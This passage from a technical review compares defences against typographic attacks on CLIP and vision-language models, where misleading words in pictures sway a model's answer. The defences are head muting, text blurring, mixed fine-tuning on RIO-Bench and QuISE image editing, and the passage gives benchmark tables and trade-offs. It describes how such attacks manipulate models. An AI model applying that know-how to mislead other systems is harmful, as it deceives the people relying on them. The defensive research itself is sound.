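The repaired models lose much of their ability to read. On a test of recognising single words from a short list, one model's score fell from 65.8% to 35.5% after the repair, and losses across models and lists ranged from about 8 to 30 points. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend these models where "the risks of text-based manipulation outweigh the utility of text recognition". That condition seems right, but the small loss on ImageNet-100 doesn't show that a deployment meets it, because text is rarely needed to classify ImageNet pictures. In a shop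 where bottles differ only in their labels, the same repair would produce the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues warned about.

Hufe and colleagues also tested a much simpler repair, running a text detector on each picture and blurring whatever it found. On ImageNet-100 with false words printed on the pictures, this was more accurate than switching off heads for all five model sizes, in one case 79.56% compared with 68.76%. It changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by no more than 0.3 points. However, the detector has to run on every picture, and any text it misses isn't blurred. The published comparison doesn't include handwritten notes, which might be harder to detect.

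The blur also has to make the words illegible. Lu and colleagues tried altering misleading text while leaving it readable, for example by rotating it or lowering its contrast. The average accuracy of two vision-language models rose from 57.08% to only 64.64%. When they removed the text or changed its meaning, accuracy reached 86.57%, close to the 88.92% on pictures without misleading text.

### Finding the right heads

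How much a head attends to text is a rough guide, because a head can attend to a word and pass on little of what it found there. The method in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* tests whether more attention to the text would strengthen what the head sends. It picks a random direction u among the head's possible outputs and computes, for every patch j,

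$$\frac{\partial F(u)}{\partial s_j}=A_j\,\big(V_j(u)-F(u)\big)$$

- s_j is the raw score that sets the attention to patch j, and A_j is the resulting attention.
- V_j(u) measures how strongly patch j's contribution points along u.
- F(u) measures the same for the head's whole output, which is the attention-weighted average of the patches.

The result is positive when a patch carries more of the direction u than the average patch. The program repeats this for many random directions, on about 1,280 unlabelled pictures with text added at the edge. It selects the heads with an unusually large share of their positive values on the text, and makes them attend only to the class token. Finding the heads takes less than a minute for each model.

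The newer method averaged 71.7% accuracy across five models on RTA-100, Azuma and Matsui's collection of 1,000 pictures with wrong tags, compared with 68.5% in Dyslexify's own published results. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was the same for both. However, one of the five models did better with Dyslexify, scoring 71.0% rather than 68.9%.

The same group has also published a method that needs neither class labels nor added text to find the heads. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) train a small network to split each head's output into many features, only a few of which are active for any picture. For each feature, they collect the pictures that activate it most and measure how similar those pictures' CLIP vectors are. The pictures for a Siamese cat feature resemble one another, while those for a lettering feature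 are a mix of book covers, watermarks and product labels. The method mutes heads whose features mostly respond to dissimilar pictures.

This search can go wrong if its pictures all carry the same few words, because CLIP then represents the jumble as similar. With only five different words on the pictures, the score barely predicted which heads were worth muting.

Liu and colleagues also record how strong each selected head's output usually is on pictures without text, and they mute the head only when its output on a new picture is well above that level. The table gives averages over five models. The results for Dyslexify and Defense-Prefix come from Liu and colleagues' reruns of those methods.

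| Repair | ImageNet-100, untouched | RTA-100 | ImageNet-100 with false words drawn in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Label-free, always on | 80.5% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| Label-free, with the switch | 81.4% | 67.7% | 74.8% |

Much of the one-point loss in the fourth row comes from the largest model, whose score fell from 85.4% to 82.1%. With the switch, it scored 84.9%.

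With the switch, the repair does almost no harm on pictures without text, but the switch doesn't distinguish false labels from true ones, so a correct "root beer" label would also trigger it. The selected heads seem to respond to the look of writing in general. When the researchers instead ranked heads by how much their output depended on added text, replacing the words with scrambled shapes hardly changed the ranking for the smallest model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that muting these heads also sacrifices legitimate reading, and they have not yet measured how much.

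### Where the system must also read

A household assistant may have to find the apple in one request and read the note in the next. It needs selective text use: using text when the question calls for it and disregarding it otherwise. Waseda and colleagues tried to teach this to the six vision-language models they had tested on RIO-Bench, their set of object and reading questions about the same scenes. They added small matrices to each model and trained them on 16,000 examples. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this took two and a half hours on one processor.

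One version of the training used only object questions about pictures with false words. The other replaced half of those with reading questions about pictures to which the researchers had added misleading text. They also tried a chain-of-thought prompt from Cheng and colleagues, which has the model describe the picture before answering. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

| Repair | Object, false word | Reading, no added text | Reading, false text |
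|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 54.5% | 49.7% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 78.7% | 50.5% | 46.2% |
| Training on object questions only | 97.6% | 15.3% | 12.0% |
| Mixed training | 97.0% | 53.2% | 50.5% |

Anyone who looked only at the first column would have picked the third repair, which makes the model much worse at reading. Mixed training scores 0.6 points lower on objects but 38 points higher on reading.

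Whether the model in the third row lost the ability to read text is less clear. It may have learned to name an object whatever the question was, since it saw no reading questions during this training. When Waseda and colleagues asked a smaller LLaVA model trained this way to read the word "iMac", it answered "computer monitor", although its attention fell on the lettering. After the same training, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B became worse at reading scene text but better, on average, at answering questions about charts, documents and diagrams. Mixed training may therefore help largely because it includes reading questions at all. Training with reading questions about unaltered pictures would show how much the misleading text adds.

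A false word also sometimes helped the trained models. After mixed training, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B got 98.0% of the object questions right with no added word and 99.2% right when the added word named something very similar to the object, which should have made the question harder. The model may have learned to rule out the printed word, which always works on RIO-Bench and helps most when that word is the most plausible wrong option. Or it may have done better because its training included pictures with similar words. Testing it on object questions with true labels would show which explanation is right.

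The gains carried over unevenly to the misleading pictures that Cheng and colleagues made. On two-option questions about these pictures, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 73.9% to 98.0% after mixed training, but LLaVA-1.5-13B's rose only from 48.5% to 62.5%.

The chain-of-thought prompt needs no training, but it roughly doubles the time per answer. It raised accuracy on objects with false words for four of the six models and lowered it for the other two, including Qwen-3-VL-8B, which fell from 72.4% to 64.0%. Reading got worse in five models and improved in Llama-3.2. The decline is unsurprising because the prompt directs the model to concentrate on visual features. A system that can already identify questions about objects could use the prompt only for those.

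### Which part of the model has to change

Waseda and colleagues repeated the mixed training while changing only the vision part of the model or only the language part.

| Part trained | LLaVA-1.5-7B, object with false word | LLaVA-1.5-7B, reading | Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, object with false word | Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 49.5% | 65.9% | 84.6% |
| Vision only | 83.8% | 41.7% | 62.3% | 84.6% |
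| Language only | 97.8% | 50.5% | 98.5% | 83.2% |
| Both | 97.9% | 53.3% | 98.5% | 84.3% |

Training the language part alone achieves almost all of the repair. This is to be expected because only the language part of these models receives the question. The vision part produces the same output whatever the user asks, so it can't include the word on the label for reading questions and leave it out for object questions.

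That seems to conflict with *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, which reports "substantial" gains on RIO-Bench from muting heads in the vision encoders of vision-language models. The gains are small, though, which removes most of the conflict. Across seven models, average accuracy on objects with false words rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points. Qwen3-VL-8B went from 70.11% to 71.69%, whereas mixed training had taken it from 72.4% to 98.7%. So changing the vision part can help a little with object questions, which is compatible with Waseda and colleagues' finding that it doesn't make models use text selectively.

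Even the small gains may have little to do with which heads were chosen. In the label-free study, Liu and colleagues compared their selected heads with an equal number of random ones. On the easy and medium object questions, the two sets differed by at most 5 answers out of 3,166. On the hard questions, the selected heads gave 28 more right answers. With CLIP, by contrast, muting random heads usually lowered ordinary accuracy much more than muting the selected ones, and the selected heads beat every random set tried.

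Hufe and colleagues had anticipated part of the difference. Their repair keeps words out of the class token, but models such as LLaVA also use the vectors for individual image patches, which can still pass the words to the language model.

Muting heads can also damage abilities unrelated to reading. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) describes a sensible check for vision-language models, which is to mute the heads that favour text and then test counting, spatial reasoning and general questions about photographs. Lower scores mean the repair removed too much, while higher scores suggest that text processing had been interfering.

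### When the model is closed

Many deployers reach a model only through a company's servers and can't retrain it or mute anything. They can still edit the picture. QuISE, which Lu and colleagues published in August 2026, works as follows:

1. The model lists the text it sees, and a separate text detector finds where it is.
2. The model picks out the text that might affect its answer to the question.
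3. A program erases that text, and the model chooses two replacement words that have nothing to do with the question or the picture.
4. The program makes two edited pictures, one with each replacement, and the model answers the question for both.

If y₀ is the answer for the original picture and y₁ and y₂ are the answers for the edited ones, the final answer is

$$\hat{y}=\begin{cases}y_1 & \text{if } y_1=y_2 \text{ and both are valid}\\ y_0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

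An empty answer or a refusal isn't valid. When the model finds no text that might matter, QuISE leaves the image unchanged and keeps y₀. When the model does find some, QuISE calls it at least six times, which could be too slow or expensive for some uses.

Lu and colleagues tested QuISE with four vision-language models on 8,558 pictures with misleading text. The repair corrected between 67.9% and 75.0% of the mistakes caused by the text, and made between 0.5% and 1.1% of the right answers wrong. The overall accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini, the only closed model, rose from 72.7% to 85.8% with QuISE. Prompting it instead to inspect suspicious text first, as Qraitem and colleagues had suggested, gave an accuracy of 71.9%.

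The harm rate counts only pictures with misleading text, so it misses errors on pictures with true labels, which should worry someone who relies on labels. Suppose a bottle of clear liquid has a true label reading "vodka", and a user asks what is in it. QuISE replaces the label with, for example, "theory" in one copy and "method" in the other. If the model answers "water" for one copy and "vodka" for the other, or says that it can't tell, QuISE falls back on the original answer, which is right. But if the model tends to call any unlabelled clear liquid water, it will answer "water" both times. Because the two answers agree, QuISE accepts "water" and discards the label, which was the only evidence of what the bottle contained.

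As a hypothetical example, if the model says "water" 90% of the time when it can't see a useful label, and its answers to the two edited pictures are independent, both answers will be "water" 81% of the time. A correctly labelled bottle of vodka then gets the right answer only 19% of the time. Real answers to two nearly identical pictures probably agree more often than independent ones would, which would make this error more common. Agreement between the edited pictures shows that the model's answer is stable without the label, but the model may still be guessing.

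Questions that ask for the text itself are safer, because removing the text usually leaves the model with no definite answer to repeat across edited pictures. Still, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B with QuISE kept only 80.49% of its original score on 1,000 reading questions about pictures without misleading text. Requiring three edited pictures to agree raised this to 83.24% but slightly lowered the recovery rate. Using one edited picture with no check for agreement reduced it to 40.46%. On pictures whose questions didn't need text, QuISE turned no right answers wrong in 9,006 trials, so the harm falls almost entirely on users who need the label.

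### Matching the repair to the need

The tests in the last column should use pictures from the intended setting, because the published accuracy losses were measured on image collections in which a correct label on the object rarely determines the answer.

| Need | Repair | Ability lost | Test to run first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name objects with a contrastive model, never using text | Mute text-carrying heads, with Dyslexify or a later method | Much of the ability to read, for every question | Cover all true text in ordinary pictures and count the answers that become wrong |
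| Name objects with any model, never using text | Detect and blur all writing | All text that the detector finds | Try handwritten, faint and curved labels that the detector may miss |
| Answer object and reading questions that arrive separately, with a contrastive model | Defense-Prefix for object questions only | Reading, if a question goes to the wrong branch | Send both kinds of question about the same pictures and count the misdirected ones |
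| Answer both kinds with a vision-language model that the deployer can train | Mixed training, including the language part | A little reading in some models, and possibly the use of true labels | Ask object questions with true labels as well as false ones |
| Resist false text with a closed vision-language model | QuISE | About a fifth of the reading score in one model, and some true labels that are the only evidence | Photograph lookalike objects with true labels and compare the answers with and without QuISE |
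| Identify the contents of lookalike containers | Keep the text, and report it as what the label says | None, but false labels can still mislead | Check a sample of real labels against the contents |
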